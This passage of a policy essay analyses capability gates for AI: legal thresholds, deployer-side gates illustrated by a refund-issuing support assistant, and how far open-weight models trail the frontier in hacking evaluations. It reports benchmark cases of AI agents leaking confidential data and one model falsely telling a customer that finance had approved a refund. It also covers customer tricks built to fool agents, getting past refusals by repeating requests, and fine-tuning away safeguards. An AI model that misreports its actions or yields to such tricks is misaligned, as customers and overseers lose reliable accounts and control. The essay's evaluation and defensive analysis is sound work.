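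In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked "each frontier AI company" to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He also wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek wider international coordination. By pacing he meant taking enough time to make models safe, without halting training altogether.

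Amodei's essay of 30 November sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The law would apply to frontier companies but not smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language account of the essay. The pacing principle amounts to a legal capability gate. The Associated Press quotes him as proposing "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. The essay gives no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would choose.

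These ideas are in some tension, because a capability threshold applies to the model while the exemption depends on the company. If a small firm's model crossed the threshold, it would be as dangerous as a large firm's, but the law would not cover it. Amodei could answer that a firm able to train such a model would no longer be small. That is a good answer for models trained from scratch, but a weaker one for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and gains some of its abilities at much lower cost. Anthropic takes distillation seriously enough to want an official channel for frontier developers to report it.

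### Where the laws draw the line

Federal legislation in the United States has largely stalled, although this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Meanwhile, state laws and the European Union's AI Act set thresholds using different combinations of computing power and company size. The table compares three of these laws with Anthropic's proposal.

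| Rule | Computing power used for training | Size of company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption | No minimum | Duties began in August 2025 |
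| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 operations | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion | Proposal of June 2026 |

*How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) gives the revenue condition for both American laws, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) gives the New York date. Illinois has a related measure, SB 315, which Anthropic supported in early 2026. Amodei describes all three state measures as transparency legislation. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents, but let them decide which results should stop a release. Exempt small firms therefore avoid a duty to publish, but the laws would not have required them to pause a release.

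The European rules come closer to a gate. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute if they have similar capabilities. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice offers providers a way to comply, and its signatories promise not to go ahead with a model if they judge its systemic risks unacceptable. Small firms get simpler ways to comply and can ask the EU's AI Office for support, but they still have to assess the risks of a model above the threshold.

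The EU has a separate rule for organisations that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the modifier generally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations of further training. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of this amount, so the rule exempts nearly every group that fine-tunes models, including one that deliberately removes a safeguard.

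Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, and revenue for the ability to pay. A threshold based on total training compute fits the argument about marginal risk, because more training usually produces a more capable model. But it misses distilled models and specialised biological ones, and it captures little of the gain from better tools or from letting a model work longer on each answer.

A revenue threshold fits the argument about fixed costs, but revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. The threshold misses state-funded institutes, universities and start-ups funded by investors. California also counts affiliates' revenue, so a company could exceed its threshold mainly by selling something other than AI. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by counting only AI-related revenue, and its alternative threshold for research spending would cover a rich start-up with no customers. But a company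 must still exceed both the compute threshold and one of the financial ones, so a developer with modest funding could publish the weights of a dangerous model and remain outside the proposed rules.

### Whether the rules protect large companies

Critics of Amodei's September essay argued that slowing AI development would protect the companies already in front. Bellamy told NPR that if the whole industry froze, whoever had the strongest model that day would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former US Federal Trade Commissioner, warned that smaller rivals would be unable to compete on quality and have to sell themselves or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said that "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Four consumers had also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI,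 alleging an illegal agreement to slow development.

These are objections to a freeze, which would hold every company in its current place. A gate stops only a model that meets its condition. If it applied only at the frontier, it could even help the companies that are behind. If a leading lab paused for six weeks while a developer six months behind kept working at its usual speed, the gap would shrink by nearly a quarter. Frosst's criticism would apply much less to such a rule, provided the leaders had not agreed on it privately.

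The competition argument is stronger against a rule that requires everyone to run the same gate, because a fixed cost burdens small companies more. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, warns that high compliance costs or vague safety standards can favour established companies. Frontier labs could meet such a rule with the evaluators and lawyers they already employ, but a start-up might have to hire a safety specialist before it could release its first model.

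Some critics go further and question the labs' motives. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the companies they are supposed to control. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports the accusation but concludes that Clark and Amodei are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei is proposing rules for a race that his own company is winning. This objection does not assume bad faith. A sincere person can still propose a rule that harms competitors, so the rule's effects matter more than the motives behind it.

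The usual reply is that the thresholds exempt small companies, and Amodei has pointed to SB 53 and the RAISE Act as examples. Frazier notes that start-ups dispute how much this protects them. They have some reason to, because under SB 53 a developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents even if its revenue is below $500 million. But very few small firms can afford a training run of that size, and the rest are exempt.

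Critics can answer that thresholds may fall. Anthropic supported SB 53, with its threshold of 10^26 operations, in 2025, and less than a year later proposed federal rules starting at 10^25, a tenth as many. The company-size condition would still protect small firms. The lower threshold doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted to burden its competitors, because better training methods let developers get more capability from the same computing power, which would give a legislator concerned only with danger a reason to lower it too. But whatever the reason for the change, a small firm can't plan around the current threshold with much confidence.

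A threshold can also start to affect smaller companies without any change in the law. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years. Companies would begin to cross compute thresholds that they could not afford to reach when lawmakers set them. Revenue conditions protect smaller companies for longer, but inflation and ordinary growth erode them too.

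American firms also face uncertainty because states may set different limits. Amodei, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that a federal law should be primarily a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A small developer with customers across the country might then have to follow the strictest state's rules. Anthropic's preference has apparently changed, since Diario TI mentions an earlier company draft, reported in October, that would have overridden state laws.

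Even a permanent exemption would leave small developers liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei wants new AI laws to leave that existing liability in place. A small firm with no legal duty to run a gate might still have to explain to a court why it tested nothing before release. A few benchmark scores and a dated decision to release would put it in a better position, and these are the cheapest parts of a gate to provide.

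## The view that companies building on other people's models should gate the use, not the model

A deployer usually has no benchmark scores of its own to show a court, because somebody else trained the model. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents. Seventeen used closed models from suppliers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and fourteen did no further training on their models. On this view, such teams should leave gating the model to its maker and gate what their own product may do with it.

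### What a deployer can and cannot stop

The comparison with frontier labs is weakest for deployers. A lab that holds back a model keeps a new ability off the market for a while, but a deployer did not create the ability, cannot remove it from the model, and cannot stop competitors from buying the same model. A travel agency that discovered its supplier's model could help with a cyberattack should tell the supplier, but cancelling its own booking assistant would protect almost nobody.

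Only the travel agency can let the model read its customers' passport numbers or charge their cards, so any harm from that access comes from its product. The marginal-risk argument may excuse a deployer from testing for biological weapons, but it doesn't excuse giving the model this access without a test.

So the gate closes on a change in what the product can reach or in the model behind it. A deployer could decide that any of these events requires a new release decision:

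- The product gains access to a new kind of data.
- It gains a tool that changes something outside the conversation, such as a customer's record.
- It can spend or pay out money, or its spending limit rises.
- A person no longer approves an action before it happens.
- A new group of users gets access, for example customers as well as staff.
- The supplier changes or retires the model, or the deployer switches to another one.

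Permissions that are low-risk separately can also be harmful together. An assistant does little harm by reading confidential notes if it only drafts text for staff, or by emailing customers if it knows only public facts, but with both permissions it can leak the notes. A deployer that reviews each permission separately would miss this risk. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models on 41 office tasks in a simulated company, three times each. Eighteen of the models sent sensitive data to the wrong audience at least once, and twelve told a customer the company's confidential score for how likely that customer was to leave.

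Many deployers already limit permissions, even if they don't call it a gate. Pan and colleagues describe agents that write bug reports but cannot touch the live system, agents that see only what their user is allowed to see, and products for outside customers in which a person must approve critical steps. Teams often start with their own employees, because mistakes do less harm there and an expert is nearby. Most of these teams lack a fixed test for deciding when to loosen the limits. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known correct answers, and relied on user feedback, live comparisons between versions, and monitoring.

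### A worked example: an assistant that can issue refunds

A 40-person company that sells camping equipment online might have a support assistant that answers questions, looks up orders, and passes about 400 refund requests a month to the support staff. If the company now wants the assistant to pay the simple ones itself, that new power triggers a gate on the use. It would not trigger a gate on the model, because the model hasn't changed.

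| Part of the gate | What the company writes down before testing |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The assistant can pay out money without a person's approval |
| Test | 300 different simulated conversations, using a copy of the order system that blocks and records every payment |
| Stopping condition | One attempted payment that breaks the refund rules, or more than 5 refusals among the 100 customers who deserve a refund |
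| Safeguard | At most $50 per refund and $500 per day, only to the card that paid |
| Decision-maker | The finance manager |
| Fallback | The assistant drafts each refund and a member of staff approves it |

In a hundred of the conversations the customer deserves a refund, in another hundred the customer does not, and in the rest the customer tries to trick the assistant. The company can adapt most of them from its own records. For the harder cases it could borrow from *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that draw bad lessons from stored memories. An agent that remembers refunding lost parcels in full may also give a full refund to a customer who signed for a delivery. Another may stop investigating small claims because checking them costs too much, and regular customers will soon notice.

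The trick can be as simple as a false claim on a support ticket. In one of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, a customer writes that the company has already approved a 20% credit, when the staff have refused it. In a paired task, the staff did approve the credit, so a model can't pass by refusing everyone. Testers also have to compare what the assistant tells customers with what it did. In the same benchmark, one model told a customer that the finance department had approved a full refund, although the model had never contacted the department.

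A support team's complaints about earlier answers can also be turned into tests. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), assessors commented on 674 answers by a support agent, and the researchers turned the recurring errors into 14 candidate checks. They kept a check only if the model failed it in more than 5% of answers and clearly more often than human staff did. That filter helped them score answers, but the camping company shouldn't copy it, because an error in 2% of its refund requests would fall below the cut-off and still cause eight wrong decisions a month.

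The test needs many conversations because a clean result on a few proves little. If the assistant makes no wrong payment in 300 varied conversations, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, provided real customers behave like the simulated ones. That would be at most four wrong refunds a month, or $200 at the $50 limit. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in Sadon and colleagues' 18 runs on refunds and order support, but by the same calculation its true rate could be as high as 15%. Those runs also repeated six tasks three times each, so they are weaker evidence than 18 separate tasks.

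This arithmetic doesn't account for a fraudster, who will keep trying until something works, but the daily limit caps the loss. If the assistant failed completely at the start of a three-day weekend, the company would lose at most $1,500 before anyone looked. The limit has to be enforced by the payment software, because a customer might persuade the assistant to ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

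Suppose the assistant breaks the rules in 4 of the 300 conversations, each time because a customer claims that a manager has agreed. The finance manager refuses to approve the launch, despite the success rate of almost 99%, because the stopping condition was a single wrong payment. The company then changes the payment software to check the order record for the manager's approval, writes some new conversations with the same trick in case the fix works only on the old ones, and runs the whole test again.

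During a pause, the company uses its fallback, which is close to what it did before. This takes some staff time, whereas a frontier lab may lose the income from a whole model. But staff who approve drafts all day can stop reading them. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify business agents for use, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure. It cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The camping company could add 20 wrong drafts to the approval queue over a month and count how many get through.

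### Testing on the supplier's timetable

The company would need to test this permission only once if the model stayed the same. Pan and colleagues' interviewees reported that prompts, tests and supporting software become fitted to one model's behaviour, and that a newer model can break them. At least one team kept old models running alongside the new ones. That works until the supplier retires the old model, so a small firm has to finish testing the replacement by the supplier's retirement date. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can avoid this deadline.

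Rerunning the tests costs fairly little in model fees, though people still have to read the results. Sadon and colleagues paid $4 to $162 per model for 123 runs, so 300 similar runs would cost roughly $10 to $400.

Skipping the test on the grounds that the new model is better in general is risky. In the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Differences between suppliers can be much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same overall violation rate of 22%, but Opus 5.5 had violations in 12 of its 18 runs on refunds and order support, where Astra had none. Opus 5.5 did better with confidential fields and planted documents, with 3 violations in 36 runs against Astra's 12. Employees of the company that sells the simulator apparently wrote the benchmark, and it could count a false statement to a customer as a violation as well as a forbidden action. Even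 so, a refund assistant that moved from one model to the other might behave very differently, and the overall score would not show the change.

*Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that fines AI sellers for trading without required approvals, shows a similar spread. Anthropic's Fable 5 had no penalised violations, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650 in fines.

Deployers often change models for commercial reasons. In June 2026 Lindy, a start-up with 25 staff, moved its product from Claude to DeepSeek because its AI bills exceeded its payroll, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions*. Mint's *A backlash against Anthropic is brewing in Silicon Valley* describes founders who turned to cheaper models after Anthropic launched products that competed with its customers'. A switch made to save money should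 trigger the same tests as one the supplier forces. The firm may be in a hurry either way, but when it chooses to switch, it can at least test first.

A supplier can also cut a customer off. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a financial technology company, after its automated systems flagged possible misuse. Staff lost access to Claude, along with their integrations and past conversations. More than 15 hours later, Anthropic called the suspension a false positive, according to Business Today's *“Never put all your eggs in one basket,” fintech CTO warns*. Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, concluded that a second supplier would keep a company running but would also mean training staff twice and maintaining more integrations. The company would also have to test both models, because it should not let a backup model issue refunds without testing it for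 that use.

In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5. Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* quotes Suvrankar Datta, who leads a health AI group at Ashoka University. His team had planned to test Fable 5 on its own medical benchmarks but went back to the older Opus 4.8. Aryan Grover, the founder of a legal technology start-up, feared that American rivals could build with a better model than his.

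In neither case did the supplier pause for safety reasons. Such a pause became a prospect in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace of development. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges had unsettled some start-ups that buy from the two labs. The companies that spoke to NPR that month responded mainly as competitors. Perplexity, an AI company in San Francisco, urged scepticism towards any firm proposing regulation that would protect its own market position.

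A customer has less to fear from a supplier pausing the release of a new model than from it suspending one already in use. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers missed an upgrade but kept the model they had. A start-up that had promised its own customers a feature requiring the next model would be in trouble, but most deployers could carry on and would have longer between forced re-tests. If a supplier withdrew a model already in use because it had found something dangerous, the camping company could send every refund request to its staff, as it did before it had the feature.

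### How often deployers test or hold back

Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, sponsored by Pacific AI, has the best recent figures by company size. Gradient Flow collected 351 responses between February and May 2025 through newsletters, partners and advertising, and did not report a response rate. About a third of the respondents, roughly 110 people, worked at organisations with 500 or fewer employees.

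| Share of respondents reporting | Small (up to 500 staff) | Medium (501 to 5,000) | Large (over 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy on permitted uses of AI | 55% | 81% | 77% |
| A role or office for AI governance | 36% | 64% | 62% |
| A plan for responding to AI incidents | 36% | 62% | 51% |
| Yearly training in safe AI use | 41% | 79% | 59% |

Small organisations are behind on every measure, but medium-sized ones are ahead of large ones on most, so a bigger budget can't be the whole explanation. The survey reports two different figures for the share of small companies that monitor their live AI systems, 9% in its summary and 29% in its closing section. Either figure could be low partly because many small firms had little to monitor, since only 4% had more than one AI system in use.

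Gradient Flow asked which measures organisations had, but not how often a failed test had delayed a launch. Zapier, which sells automation software, came closer to asking that. *The future of AI governance in 2026* reports that 93% of Zapier's respondents said governance constraints at least occasionally kept an AI project from reaching production. "At least occasionally" could mean once, and a slow approval queue can stop a project that hasn't failed any test. According to Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, the 200 respondents all worked at companies with 1,000 or more employees, so we can learn very little from the figure about a firm with 40 employees.

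Companies seem more willing to restrict AI agents than to practise stopping them. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports a survey by the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton, which found that 95% of organisations do not let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review, but only one in five had tested a plan for AI failures. The blog Shadow AI Watch says the respondents were 950 senior US leaders describing their own companies in February and March 2026. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and security, got a similar result in Europe. Most organisations in its 2026 poll could not quickly stop a malfunctioning AI system, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026). A gate on use depends on that ability, because a fallback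 is useless if nobody knows how to switch to it.

These surveys count policies and plans, but include no example of a small deployer that held a product back or released one too early. The closest example of caution is Datta's group, which meant to test Fable 5 before building anything around it, but the American order ended its plan before any test could give it a reason to stop.

### Whether this is just product testing

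A software engineer could fairly object that the refund example contains nothing new, since companies used spending limits, trial runs and approval rules long before language models existed. An October 2026 opinion piece in the Observer says that the software industry used to call a product "enterprise grade" after this kind of testing and hardening, and that companies already do much the same with AI before they use it widely. Calling it a capability gate may also make the deployer's work sound more important than it is, because a deployer's mistakes usually lead to financial loss and embarrassment rather than deaths.

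The objection is right about the tests and the safeguards, but deployers can still usefully copy the frontier labs' habit of setting the stopping condition before anyone has seen a score. Good product teams already do this, and calling it a gate adds nothing for them. Other teams test the product first and then discuss whether the results are good enough. In Gradient Flow's survey, 54% of respondents at small organisations named pressure to reach the market quickly as an obstacle to AI governance, so many of those discussions will take place under pressure to launch.

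Sadon and colleagues' benchmark shows how much can depend on grading decisions made after the results are in. They settled some of their rules after seeing a first version of the results, including when a premature claim of success counts as false. The new rules turned 33 runs into violations and raised Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate from 17% to 22%. They disclosed this, and no product launch depended on the answer. A company with a pass mark of 20% and a launch days away could settle the same questions the other way and honestly believe it was only clarifying the rules.

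A deployer that gates use still depends on the supplier's own gate. As the writer in the Observer argues, companies cannot reduce every risk of a powerful model themselves, so somebody has to test it before they receive it. The camping company can cap its refunds and block questions unrelated to tents, but if a customer gets past the block and asks for help with malware, whether they get it depends largely on what the supplier did before release.

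## Whether models behind the frontier are dangerous enough to hold back

That supplier may itself be behind the frontier. On the frontier-only view, it would then have little to test for, because an attacker would choose a stronger model. Researchers have checked part of this claim, mostly on open-weight models from large Chinese developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. These companies trail the frontier labs but are well ahead of a thirty-person start-up, so their results describe the most capable of the smaller organisations.

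### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

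The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted the open model as caught up if it beat the older one in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous standard. When they required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

The true gap may be even wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Frontier labs also hold back some of their most capable models, so those models never get a score.

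The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skill directly, because an overall index can't show how far open models trail on one dangerous ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, compares Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

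AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

The network result is the weaker evidence of the two because it comes from fewer tests, and because a model may stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan. V4-Pro did worse on the network tests than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been a leader even then. But AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance, so it probably underestimated both open models slightly.

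AISI warned against using these figures to draw conclusions about any other ability. It also said the figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

Other estimates of the lag vary with the ability and the method. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), placed GLM-5.2 about four months behind the frontier in hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking, as of October. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, gives a range of 3 to 12 months across abilities.

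A small developer is probably among the slower ones to catch up with the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Even a year is a short lag for a developer that expects never to need a capability gate.

### Whether the April abilities became public on schedule

The two models behind the April jump were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, and OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5 without publishing the weights. If open-weight developers had kept to the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured, anyone could have downloaded a model with comparable abilities by November, and possibly as early as August.

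Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and British and American government testers examined it before the weights were public. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed all of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Moonshot has since published the weights, as TechInformed reported.

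Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. The testers used ExploitBench, which is based on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running an attacker's own code, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later. The table puts the results together.

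| Model | Average steps completed in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 17 | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | n/a | 54.4% |
| Strongest closed US models | 28.5 | 78.0% |

The last two ExploitBench scores are Z.ai's own figures, reported by the news site baeke.info (2026), and the 78.0% is for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Z.ai also reported 24.4% for GLM-5.2, almost exactly what the government testers found, so its figures deserve some trust. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, so the table probably overstates the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, the April model.

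Other results support the same conclusion. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3, working with Chinese security teams, found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Mythos Preview similarly found thousands of serious flaws, although the two sets of flaws may not be comparable in severity. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

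So a weaker version of the April abilities did become public, at about the time expected from the lag. It is unclear whether an open-weight model had fully matched Mythos Preview by then. Epoch AI estimates the lag at six to seven months. Counting back that far from mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, around the time of the jump. Counting back from GLM-5.3's launch in August gives January or February, before the jump.

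### When a follower is the first to publish an ability

On the network test, Kimi K3 finished 11.5 steps behind the strongest closed models and 6 steps ahead of the best earlier open-weight model. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was 23.6 points behind Mythos 5 and 22.4 points ahead of Kimi K3. Both releases therefore gave much more capability to attackers who cannot get a frontier lab's help.

When a frontier lab withholds a model, a follower may be the first to make similar abilities freely available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) pointed out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

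UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for their tests, so an ordinary customer would get less help than the table suggests. A skilled attacker might get round the safeguards and still get most of that help. Bengio and colleagues write in the Singapore Consensus that people can consistently get round released models' safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. If that were equally true of safeguards against hacking, models behind the frontier would add less to what attackers can do.

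Only the leading open-weight developer in a given field is in this position. Suppose a start-up had finished a coding model in December 2026 that scored 20% on ExploitBench. Attackers could already download GLM-5.3 for free, so withholding the start-up's model would deny them almost nothing, and the marginal-risk premise would hold. The same is probably true of most small developers for most abilities, unless their model is unusually good at something.

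Price can complicate the comparison. On tasks that V4-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $0.28 for V4-Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts may gain a good deal from a model that offers no new capabilities but costs about a forty-fifth as much to use.

OpenAI faced a borderline case before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. According to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, but OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could still add some new biological capability. The company went ahead with the release.

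Groups that fine-tune other people's models can't assume that they are always followers either. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model on finding flaws, so part of the increase was deliberate. The compute-based forecast in METR's draft policy would have missed the increase. Few fine-tuning groups could afford as much further training as Z.ai, but anyone who trains a public model on a sensitive skill could be the first to publish a stronger version.

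### What a developer gives up when it publishes the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer filter, restrict or recall the model if users find a dangerous ability after launch. People run their copies on private machines, so no one can count the harmful uses or trace them to a user. If the developer later fixes a flaw, the corrected version protects only those who install it, and an attacker will keep the old one.

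The safeguards built into the weights are weak. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, mostly in one category, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Stronger refusals would not have helped for long, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

Modifying and running the largest models takes skill and expensive hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), written by the social enterprise Concordia AI with Z.ai, acknowledges that this limits direct misuse of such models mainly to well-resourced groups. But one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, after which less skilled people can use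 it too. Small models are easier to misuse from the start, so the cost of hardware protects a small developer less than it protects Moonshot.

There is also a strong case for releasing the weights. Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own systems without sending confidential code to a supplier, and outside researchers can check the developer's claims. Z.ai's list of flaws is an example of the defensive use. However, Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. An attacker needs only one working exploit, so a defender has to fix every serious flaw and get the fixes to users.

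An open-weight release can't be undone, so a developer has a reason to wait when the evidence of danger is unclear. If it waits three months and the model proves harmless, it has lost three months of use and perhaps some customers. Waiting can also reduce the marginal risk of release without any new safeguard, because a rival may publish an equally capable model in the meantime. But if every developer expects a rival to publish next month, each has little reason to hold back, and the capability becomes public as fast as if nobody had worried about it.

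### Checks before an open-weight release

The open-weight frameworks of 2026 concentrate on the period before release, when the developer can still hold the model back. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is the most detailed, recommend a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's filters and account checks reduce some of the risk. A model may therefore be too dangerous to release with open weights even if the company could safely sell access to it through its own servers.

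They also want developers to test the most dangerous version of the model that someone else could make from it. The developer trains a copy for misuse, or alters its weights directly, and then measures what the copy can do. Auditors need full access to the weights so that they can run such tests too. Bengio and colleagues also give these tests high priority, because testing the finished model shows only what users would see if they never modified it.

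The developer then compares the results with the tools and models already available, and places the release in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even after hostile modification, and the developer publishes the weights with ordinary documentation.
- In the yellow zone, it restricts or stages the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first or offering the model only through its own servers.
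- In the red zone, it suspends the release until it has reassessed the model.

The developer repeats the affected tests if the training data, later training, tools or form of release changes materially. Tse and colleagues also ask it to review its threshold from time to time, as risk builds up across successive releases.

Zhang would have the developer first write down whom it is worried about. His scheme describes an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The same model may greatly help a small criminal group but add nothing for a state laboratory, so a developer that leaves the attacker undefined can wait for the scores and then pick whichever attacker makes its model look safer. This step takes a small team a day or two, far less than the tests that follow.

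Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the closest a company behind the frontier has come to a real trial of these ideas. Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that a Concordia AI researcher told Reuters he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example of staged release, though three of their framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai.

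Z.ai was able to delay a release, but the delay seems to have been a fixed waiting period rather than a capability gate. The company announced its length on the first day, before the safety tests were complete, and a month earlier the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework at Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks. Once Z.ai's weights were public, users could remove any refusals the company had strengthened during the two-week delay.

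The lasting benefit was two weeks for defenders, which is not much time. When Z.ai announced the model, it had disclosed 53 of the 2,436 flaws and was keeping the rest secret, presumably so the software's maintainers could fix them first. Security researchers commonly allow up to 90 days for such fixes.

The framework is weak for developers behind the frontier because it sets the amount of testing by comparing a model with the best closed ones, and calls only for lighter measures when the model is well below them. Kimi K3 was well below them but still went further than any earlier open-weight model on the government's network test. A small developer would do better to decide how much to test by comparing its model with the best public one in the relevant field. It would also have to supply its own numbers, because Tse and colleagues leave the choice of zone to an overall judgement and take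 their red lines from a companion document.

### Biological models, where a small maker can be the leader

The lag figures are almost useless for models that work on biological data, because the leader in a narrow field may be a university group. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black give the example of Boltz-1 in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an article for the research organisation GovAI. Three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1 in four months, and it matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures. Righetti and colleagues also estimate that training the earlier AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on current hardware.

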